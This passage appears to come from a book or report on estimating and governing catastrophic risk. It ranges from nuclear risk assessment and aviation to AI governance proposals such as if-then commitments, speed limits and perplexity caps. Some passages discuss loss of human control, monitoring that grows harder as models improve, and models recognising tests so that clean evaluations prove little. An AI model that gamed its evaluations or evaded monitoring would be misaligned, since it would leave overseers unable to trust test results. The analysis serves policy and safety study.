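Suppose the analysts report a 10⁻⁹ chance of the catastrophe. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysts' argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe. The reader's total is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the analysts refined their figure to 10⁻¹², the total would hardly change.

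The chance that an analysis is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this estimate as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although they know that a life may depend on it.

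Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds: an inadequate background theory, a model that leaves out something that matters, and a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through such a mistake, when a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's expected metric ones. A failure mode missing from a risk register is a flaw in the model. The formula therefore allows for unknown failure modes, which the sum Σ pᵢhᵢ leaves out.

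Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed analysis can overstate the danger when its estimate is moderate. If the estimate is 10 per cent, correcting for possible flaws would make little difference either way. When the estimate is one in a billion, however, the true probability could be much higher but hardly any lower, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises the overall estimate.

Any argument that a failure is improbable might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues say that adding a second, independent argument reduces the problem. Suppose two arguments each support the figure of one in a billion, and each has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the chance of failure when both are flawed is again one in 1,000, this adds only one in a billion, for a total of about two in a billion. But two teams that learned from the same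 textbooks and use the same failure data may make the same mistakes, so their arguments may not be independent.

The hardest number to defend is P(X|not A). Someone who finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge still doesn't know how likely the bridge is to fall. For a similar case, Littlewood and Strigini suggest the cautious assumption that the system fails whenever the assumption behind the calculation is false. In the example, this sets P(X|not A) to 1 and gives a total of about 1 in 1,000. A more optimistic value of one in a million gives a total of two in a billion. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing that an estimate shouldn't be trusted than for producing a reliable one.

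In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told a workshop that expensive analyses are often wrong when they put the probability of accidents as low as the authorities require. He added that he wasn't talking about human wickedness.

### Nuclear risk assessment

In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, the US plutonium works that General Electric (GE) ran for the government, proposed a way to estimate the chance of a disaster. GE would treat the disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the chance of each, and combine the estimates. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400* that GE concluded eight months later that it couldn't get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew both statistics and the reactors.

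The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could estimate the harm from an accident but not its likelihood. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 report that put the worst case at 3,400 deaths. Experts guessed that the chance was around one in a million for each year a reactor ran. The AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

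For an update in the mid-1960s, a contractor used limited operating data to calculate that the chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement, ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Regulatory staff found the estimates useless, and the AEC didn't publish the update.

From 1969, experts disagreed just as widely on a narrower question, how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail to respond to a routine disturbance. GE claimed that the odds were less than one in 400 trillion. AEC staff put the chance that the shutdown system would fail at about 1 in 1,000, and experts in three countries gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the whole event, a disturbance followed by a failed shutdown. One reason for the higher figures was that a single fire or manufacturing defect could disable several protections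 together. A defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor in this way.

The formula from Ord and colleagues shows how sensitive GE's figure was to error. Suppose there was one chance in a million that GE had overlooked such a defect, and one chance in 100 that the defect would then block a shutdown. That possibility alone would add 10⁻⁸ to the estimate, about four million times GE's total.

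In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a full study. Nearly 60 experts worked on it, and the final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. Such an assessment estimates the frequency of accidents by combining the probabilities of component failures and human errors.

The method combines fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with an initial fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. In a small example with invented figures, a cooling pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency cooling fails to start one time in 100. If it fails, the containment building lets radiation escape one time in 10.

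| After the leak | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

Damage to the reactor core occurs in the last two rows, so its frequency is 0.00001, or once in 100,000 reactor-years. The figure of 1 in 100 would come from a fault tree for the cooling system. The analyst draws an event tree for every initial fault on her list and adds up the frequencies of core damage. Leaving an initial fault off the list has the same effect as assuming it is impossible, as it did with the chatbot's register.

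Critics attacked WASH-1400's calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, asked the physicist Harold Lewis to chair an outside review. According to an NRC history, the 1978 Lewis report praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected that the summary's "soothing tones" hid the uncertainty. In 1979 the commission accepted these findings and told its staff to be careful with probabilistic methods.

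Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator mistakes as important contributors to risk. Both played a part in the accident, and the study's reputation recovered.

Defenders of risk assessment could now argue that it is useful for ranking weak points even when nobody should trust its total. If every estimate is ten times too low, the total is too, but the ranking doesn't change. Regulators had traditionally chosen a set of credible accidents and required a design that could survive them. GE had complained years earlier that this approach overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. WASH-1400 gave small leaks more weight by estimating their frequency as well as their consequences.

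This defence has limits, because estimates can be wrong by different factors, which changes the ranking, and a fault missing from the list is not ranked. Littlewood and Strigini note that conventional assessments ignored design mistakes, although these seem to have caused many accidents. One success is also weak evidence for a study that named many possible contributors. Still, Three Mile Island was a fair test in one respect, because WASH-1400 listed those contributors before the accident.

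Operating history can at least rule out the extreme totals. The world has had around 400 power reactors since the late 1980s. At one major accident in 500 reactor-years, they would have had about eight every decade, far more than have occurred. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year would mean one about every 250,000 years, but Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 were only 25 years apart. Chernobyl's reactor was very different from the American reactors in the estimates, so its accident is weaker evidence against those estimates than Fukushima's.

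History is less useful for choosing between more moderate estimates. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima could count as three cases of core damage or as five, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima after one tsunami. Even with an agreed count of three, the 95 per cent range for the expected number of accidents runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, a factor of 14, because of chance alone. The record is also too short to confirm that reactors meet the strictest targets. During the shutdown debate, the AEC's staff adopted an informal goal of 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for any single accident scenario. By the rule of three, 400 reactors would have to run for 75,000 years without that accident to show that they met the goal.

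British nuclear guidelines dealt with this by limiting how reliable designers could assume safety-critical software to be. Littlewood and Strigini report that designers could never assume a chance of failure when needed lower than 1 in 10,000. A designer who needed a lower figure for the plant had to add a separate safety mechanism.

### What long service can show

Nobody can test a new airliner for 3 billion hours, yet passengers have good reason to trust it. The sociologist John Downer argues that the industry knows how reliable its airliners are from long service with designs that change slowly. If he is right, much of the evidence that a new airliner is reliable comes from the older ones it resembles.

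A fleet of 10,000 airliners of the same type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly 30 million hours a year and take a century to reach 3 billion. Even with a fleet that large, the estimate has to draw on evidence from earlier aircraft, which is legitimate only if the new aircraft would fail in much the same ways and about as often.

Littlewood and Strigini set out the conditions under which the record of earlier versions can count as evidence about a new one. The designers must replace a part that has proved weak and show by ordinary tests that the new part is better. The parts must affect each other in simple, well-understood ways, so that improving one improves the whole. Each version must also stay in service long enough to build up a convincing record. The argument can fail even for machines, since strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to another. In some large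 programs, repairs eventually become as likely to make things worse as better.

The safety of a developer's earlier products is weak evidence that its methods will produce another safe one. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all n earlier products met the target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that is 9 in 10. A one-in-ten chance of missing the target is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

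Frontier AI has an advantage over aviation because it gets more use. A hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 3 billion in a month. If none of them led to a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate would be one in a billion conversations. That would be evidence about harms that happen quickly and get reported. It would be much weaker evidence about a harm that takes months of conversations to develop, because no case could fully develop within a month, however many people used the product.

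The evidence also loses value when the developer replaces the model. Unlike replacing one weak part, further training can change many weights at once, and nobody understands their interactions well enough to predict which behaviour will stay the same. The developer could make smaller changes and keep each version in service for longer, but moving more slowly would put it at a disadvantage while competitors keep releasing new models. It could also keep the filters and permissions around the model stable, since engineers can understand and test those separately.

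Long service has another drawback, because some of the lessons come from accidents. Airlines could keep flying after a crash and apply what investigators learned. A society can't sensibly learn this way about a failure so harmful that even the first would be unacceptable. Downer's argument gives little reassurance about such failures, and it would apply equally to a new kind of aircraft that could destroy a city when it crashed.

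### Putting numbers on AI risk

Some researchers are nevertheless adapting the older methods to AI. Campos and colleagues (2025), cited by Ziosi and colleagues, propose a complete risk management framework that draws on nuclear power and aviation. With such an approach, an analyst can estimate the chance of a harm by breaking it into steps, as in an event tree, and estimating the chance of each step.

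The example below uses invented figures and concerns criminals who use a chatbot to write fake invoices. For each factor, the analyst is 90 per cent sure that the true value lies between the low figure and the high figure, which is about ten times as large.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals who try it in a year | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Invoices each one sends | 6 | 20 | 60 |
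| Share that victims pay | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Loss per paid invoice | £1,600 | £5,000 | £16,000 |

Multiplying the middle figures gives a yearly loss of £1 million. The range around it depends on how the analyst's errors are related. If they are unrelated, some cancel out, and the 90 per cent range runs from about £100,000 to £10 million. If they are all in the same direction, perhaps because the analyst is generally too alarmed about AI, the total could be anywhere from about £10,000 to £100 million. Two careful analysts could therefore differ a hundredfold without either having made an obvious mistake.

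The loss the chatbot adds is even harder to estimate. Criminals sent fake invoices before chatbots existed, so the analyst has to subtract what they would have stolen anyway. If that is £800,000 of a £1 million total, the chatbot added £200,000. But a 25 per cent error in the £800,000 would either double the added loss or reduce it to zero.

Fraud is also one of the easier cases, because an analyst can check each factor against bank and police records. Nobody has comparable records for a biological attack with help from AI, so an analyst has to rely on expert judgement, as the underwriters do in Dark Speculation. Experts on nuclear reactors once produced estimates ranging from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10¹⁶, even though people had designed the reactors part by part. Close agreement among AI experts would therefore need some explanation. They might have good evidence, or they might just have read one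 another's work.

The model can still help the developer choose between safeguards when the total expected loss is unknown. A filter that stops half of the fake invoices halves the expected loss, whether the total is £100,000 or £10 million, provided that the criminals don't adapt. If requiring identity checks would stop three-quarters of them at the same cost, the developer should prefer the checks. But this comparison doesn't show whether the remaining loss is low enough to release the chatbot.

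## Setting limits when the odds are unknown

A developer can sometimes choose well without a precise estimate of the danger. Suppose a company has trained a model that may contain a severe flaw. It can release the model to everyone at once, release it in stages to larger groups, or wait while its researchers keep looking for flaws. The invented point values below count the benefits and harms to everyone, not only to the company.

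| Choice | No severe flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 100 | −10,000 |
| Staged release | 80 | −500 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 |

If the model has a flaw, a staged release does far less harm than a full launch because the company finds the problem while only the first group has the model, and then withdraws it.

### Four decision rules

The most familiar rule is to weight each payoff by its probability and pick the option with the highest total, or expected value. Let q be the chance of a severe flaw. The expected values are

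Launch: 100(1 − q) − 10,000q = 100 − 10,100q

Staged release: 80(1 − q) − 500q = 80 − 580q

Wait: 20(1 − q) = 20 − 20q

Launching and staging are equally good when 9,520q = 20, which makes q about 0.2 per cent. Staging and waiting are equally good when 560q = 60, which makes q about 10.7 per cent. Between those figures, staging is best, so an expert who thinks the chance of a flaw is 1 per cent and another who thinks it is 10 per cent will both recommend it. The company needs a better estimate only if its experts disagree across a boundary, for instance if one says 10 per cent and another says 20.

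Other rules don't use probabilities. A company that follows maximin picks the option whose worst payoff is least bad. Here the worst payoffs are −10,000, −500 and 0, so it waits. But maximin ignores everything else, so the company would still wait even if staging could gain a million points and lose only one.

Minimax regret accounts for missed benefits. An option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff in the same column.

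| Choice | Regret if no flaw | Regret if flaw | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Staged release | 20 | 500 | 500 |
| Wait | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The company picks the smallest figure in the last column, so again it waits. But if a flaw in a staged release lost the company only 70 points, the largest regret from staging would be 70, and the company would stage the release under this rule but still wait under maximin.

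A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose the company could also launch without any filters, which is worth 700 points if there is no flaw and −20,000 if there is. The largest regret is now 620 for staging and 680 for waiting, so the company switches from waiting to staging. Maximin and minimax regret also use no evidence about the odds. Without the added option, the company would wait under either rule even if it had excellent grounds for thinking that q was one in a billion.

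Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed robust decision-making for people who can't agree on the odds but don't want to ignore them. The analyst tries each plan under a wide range of assumptions, finds where it does badly, and changes it. Suppose the company's experts put q anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent. Staged release is worth 74 points at the low end and −7 at the high end. The analyst therefore proposes a much smaller first group, which gains 60 points if there is no flaw and loses 200 if there is. This plan is worth 57 points at the low end and 21 at the high end. It beats waiting across the whole range, so nobody has to settle on a value for q.

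All four rules still need the payoffs, and the −500 is especially easy to get wrong. If thieves copied the model's weights during the first stage, the company could no longer withdraw the model, and a flaw might do the full 10,000 points of damage. Staging would then never beat launching. An analyst who can't list the failure modes doesn't know whether the flaw is of this kind. She would arguably gain more by estimating how much harm could happen before anyone stopped it than by refining q.

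### Precaution

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, so a developer would have to show that a product is safe before selling it.

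Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who holds back a new medicine spares patients its side effects but leaves them with the disease. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. The table shows how this can happen. Suppose the model could help to end an epidemic, so that waiting has a payoff of −600 if there is no flaw. That is now the worst payoff from waiting, and a company that follows maximin will choose staging instead.

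The usual reply is to limit when the principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when nobody has reliable odds, the cautious option gives up little that people care about, and the other options could credibly lead to outcomes that nobody could accept. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophe, provided that people also weigh the drawbacks of those precautions. These limits resolve the paralysis when only one option could end in catastrophe, but not when people fear a catastrophe either way.

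Many people in the argument over AI fear large losses both from going ahead and from waiting. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and one of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In effect, he assigns a very large loss to waiting. Someone who thinks the United States could slow down and keep its lead, or reach an agreement with China, would assign a much smaller one. The precautionary principle can't settle which of them is right.

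### Collingridge's dilemma

People who agree on how much caution they want still have to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is expensive and slow.

The hospital's booking agent would go through both stages. In the agent's first week, the hospital could switch it off and give the work back to the clerks. Three years later, the manager discovers that the agent has been giving worse slots to patients who write in poor English. By then the clerks have left, the pharmacy and the ambulance service have connected their own software to the agent, and switching it off would take a year.

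Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. The hospital could keep a few clerks in practice, for example, and run one clinic without the agent. This costs money every year and may look wasteful until something goes wrong. Some decisions can't be made easy to correct. A company can change the filters on its own chatbot overnight, but it can't recall the copies of a model's weights once it has published them.

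### If-then commitments

One way around the dilemma is to agree in advance how to respond if a model gains a dangerous ability. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out this idea. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. The dangerous ability is called a capability threshold.

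To write such a commitment, the developer starts with a threat, such as an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon. It works out what help he would need from a model and designs tests for whether the model can provide it. Then it decides which safeguards would be enough, perhaps a filter he can't get around and security that keeps thieves from taking the weights. It also has to test often enough during training to notice when the model is approaching the threshold.

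Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help an amateur make a weapon gives up little by promising to act if one does. Staged release also doesn't require the two sides to agree on the odds.

Each threshold has to start from a known threat. A threshold for biological weapons protects against a harm that nobody has described only if the same safeguards happen to help. Strong security for the model's weights would help, because it keeps thieves from using the model for any purpose. A company can also drop its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

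### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Tests can show that a model has an ability, but they rarely show that it lacks one, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts or given the model too little time. A developer therefore has to decide what to do when the results are unclear.

Suppose 100 models are tested for a dangerous ability, and 10 of them have it. The tests confirm the ability in 6 of the 10 and clear 70 of the 90 harmless models. That leaves 24 undecided, 4 of them dangerous. If developers add safeguards only when tests confirm the ability, those 4 dangerous models go without. A stricter rule, adding safeguards whenever tests can't rule the ability out, covers all 10 dangerous models but also 20 harmless ones. The stricter rule is better if a dangerous model without safeguards does more than five times as much harm as a needless set of safeguards.

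The stricter rule, under which developers take precautions until a danger is ruled out, also gives them a financial reason to improve their tests. Weak tests save developers money when they act only on proof of danger, but under the stricter rule a developer with better tests can clear more of its harmless models and avoid the expense of precautions. However, "ruled out" has no fixed meaning, so a developer in a hurry can settle for weaker evidence.

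OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, applied the stricter rule to its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026. The 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework has two main levels for dangerous capabilities. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems without human help.

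On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company called Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced requests about computer attacks, and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

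If OpenAI had waited for proof, it could have spent those 25 days working on a Critical model under weaker controls, so the rule did what its supporters want. But OpenAI also judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. And a Critical rating, the top level of its framework, does not mean "stop", since it led to a restricted release rather than no release. That is consistent with an if-then commitment, which says what a developer must do before it goes ahead.

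### Deciding what is acceptable

A threshold sets when a developer should act, but not how much risk the developer may leave in place. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies to state in writing how much risk they will accept. Companies can follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

For each large-scale risk, a provider defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with development or release only if it is. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can gain new ones after testing, and users can get around safeguards.

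Suppose a provider places a model in the top tier for computer attacks when it can complete half of a set of difficult break-ins. The provider suspects that its tests reveal only some of what the model can do, so it applies the top-tier safeguards at 30 per cent. It adds this 20-point margin because it doesn't know how much the tests miss. Nobody can say whether 20 points is right, but a reviewer can see the figure and ask why it isn't larger.

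The Code names four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks. But each provider sets its own acceptance criteria, so two companies can follow the Code and accept quite different levels of danger.

Few of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 contained anything so definite. The scoring used 65 criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, and the frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. Companies generally did not state a numerical level of risk they would accept or a level of capability at which they would stop development. A framework without such a stopping point mostly commits the company to adding safeguards.

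A company that sets its own limit may also choose a bad one because it doesn't bear most of the harm. If the company in the table keeps all the benefits but bears only 1 per cent of the damage, it loses 100 points from a flaw after a launch and 5 after a staged release. Launching is then its best choice for any q below about 17 per cent, although for everyone taken together launching is best only below 0.2 per cent.

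### Amodei's five principles

In September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November, he proposed that the US government set some of the limits and outlined a law with five principles.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
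| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get roughly the same access as employees |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model can't help to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | Companies can't train or deploy more capable models unless their safeguards meet matching standards |

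Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants a law because the "defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public, even if most companies are careful. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they have obeyed the rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter ones. Liability would bring a company's possible losses closer to the public's, but would not make them equal, because no company can pay for damage greater than everything it owns.

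The pacing principle is a legally binding if-then commitment, so it also needs known threats and good tests. The speed limit is more unusual. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then build still better ones. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let this happen without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says that models can't yet do it but may be able to soon. The article also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

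Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes the CEO comparing the waiting period to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would have two or three months to study each model before it helped design the next. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes a further provision that would let an agency extend the wait considerably.

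A fixed wait has an advantage when nobody can list the failure modes, because it applies whether or not anyone suspects a particular problem. Someone only has to decide that a model is much more capable than the last. But tests that can't detect a flaw on day 1 will still miss it on day 90 unless people use the time to invent better ones.

The waiting period may not do much to delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence, either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project research group's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse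 than the new one. Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

These figures come from one model of something that has never happened, so the exact number of days means little. The reason behind them is more convincing and would apply in most models. Gould and Bostock's result also leaves out any delay from the other four principles. An agency's decision to block a single training run for a year would matter more than all the waiting periods together.

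The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that they constrain companies yet. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. As evidence, he points to Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with a California law while keeping another as its own policy. The independent assessors that Ziosi and colleagues want would help, but only if they could require a better report.

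### OpenAI's capability limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further.

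Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what they intend, if it were far beyond their understanding. Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid extremely well, but its plans are too complicated for any engineer to follow. The engineers can't tell a good plan from a bad one, so they approve everything, and they have lost control even though the system has no hidden flaw.

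OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. One that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2, so a lower score means better prediction. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable at most things, so a limit based on perplexity doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous abilities in advance. This is useful because the limit should cover unknown failure modes as well as known ones.

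A developer can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity, for instance by letting it reason step by step. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts this, and also accepts that companies can't easily compare their scores. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI would therefore use other tests alongside perplexity. It would also make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, and it says monitoring gets harder as models improve.

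The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

### Those who want a ban

Some critics think both companies are offering far too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Sanders's view that a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

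The statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, similarly imagines a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop. He first described the proposal in Amodei's September essay as slowing to 50 km/h, then changed that to 85 when he read about Anthropic's 14-day wait.

The comparison works if the driver can stop safely and loses little by doing so. Amodei denies this because he thinks other drivers would keep going and something valuable lies ahead. He could clarify which reason he depends on by saying, as thezvi suggests, whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. If he would, the disagreement is mainly about whether such an agreement is possible, and if not, it is about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely.

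Common Dreams also reports a more technical objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They say regulators can't approve models case by case, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose. Under such a system, companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This is the strongest argument against Amodei's testing principle. The problems with test evidence support it, because three thousand clean tests prove little if the model recognised most of them as tests.

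Even a ban would require officials to decide which models count as superintelligent, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Officials could instead limit the computing power used in training, which they can measure beforehand, but that would catch some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need little computing power. A supporter of the ban can reply that a crude limit far from the danger is safer than a precise one close to it. The safety margin in the EU Code is based on the same reasoning.

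Others doubt that Anthropic means what Amodei writes. In October a draft bill from the company leaked, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to change it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, agrees with much of the November essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. As a test, he proposes that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

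### Those who distrust the regulator

Critics on the other side worry about giving the government this much power. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says Amodei writes pages about making AI behave well but none about the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that rules only the largest companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition.

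His complaint about officials is partly unfair. Stanton reports that Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But a well-defined process can still give bad results. An agency gets the blame if it approves a model that causes a disaster, and hardly anyone notices if it blocks a harmless one. Its officials therefore have more reason to wait than everyone else does, just as the company has more reason to launch.

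The strength of the complaint about competition depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so a small firm that builds ordinary products would be exempt, but one trying to catch up with Anthropic would not. That firm would have to pay lawyers and assessors and wait months before its first sale. Congress could have the government pay for the testing. It could also give the agency a deadline for each decision and let companies appeal to a court, though with a deadline some models would go on sale before testing was finished.

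## Limiting harm from unforeseen failures with stages and layers

Staged release can limit the harm from failures nobody has foreseen, because such a failure hurts only the first group to receive the technology. Builders can also put several barriers between a failure and the people it might hurt, so that one broken barrier doesn't lead to harm. Medicine relies mainly on the first method and nuclear power on the second. Neither method needs a complete list of possible failures, but both have failed when their other assumptions were wrong.

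### How medicine came to test in stages

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval because she wanted better evidence of safety. But companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision, and about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide that way. Officials linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the country.

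Those 20,000 patients were in effect an early stage, since far more people would have taken the drug if it had gone on sale. This stage was nearly useless as a test. Many of the doctors kept no records of who had taken the tablets. The drug also does its damage within weeks of conception, and in the 1960s nobody could see it until the birth, around eight months later.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Until then, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed time. The amendments required the FDA to approve each new drug before it could be sold, and required the company to show in controlled studies that the drug worked. The company also had to report serious side effects after the drug went on sale. Companies now usually test a drug in the following stages, and go on to the next only if the results so far are good enough.

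| Phase | Typical number of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Find a dose that people can tolerate |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug seems to work, and find common side effects |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment |
| 4, after approval | Thousands or more | Look for rare and slow harms |

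The FDA can approve a drug without knowing how it works. It approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about the mechanism. In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. If a harm is more common among those who took it, researchers can detect the harm without having predicted it or knowing its cause.

### What a trial of 3,000 people misses

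A side effect that never appears among 3,000 patients could still affect up to 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. The table shows how likely a trial of this size is to miss side effects of different frequencies, and how many people each would hurt if a million took the drug.

| True rate | Chance of no case among 3,000 | Cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
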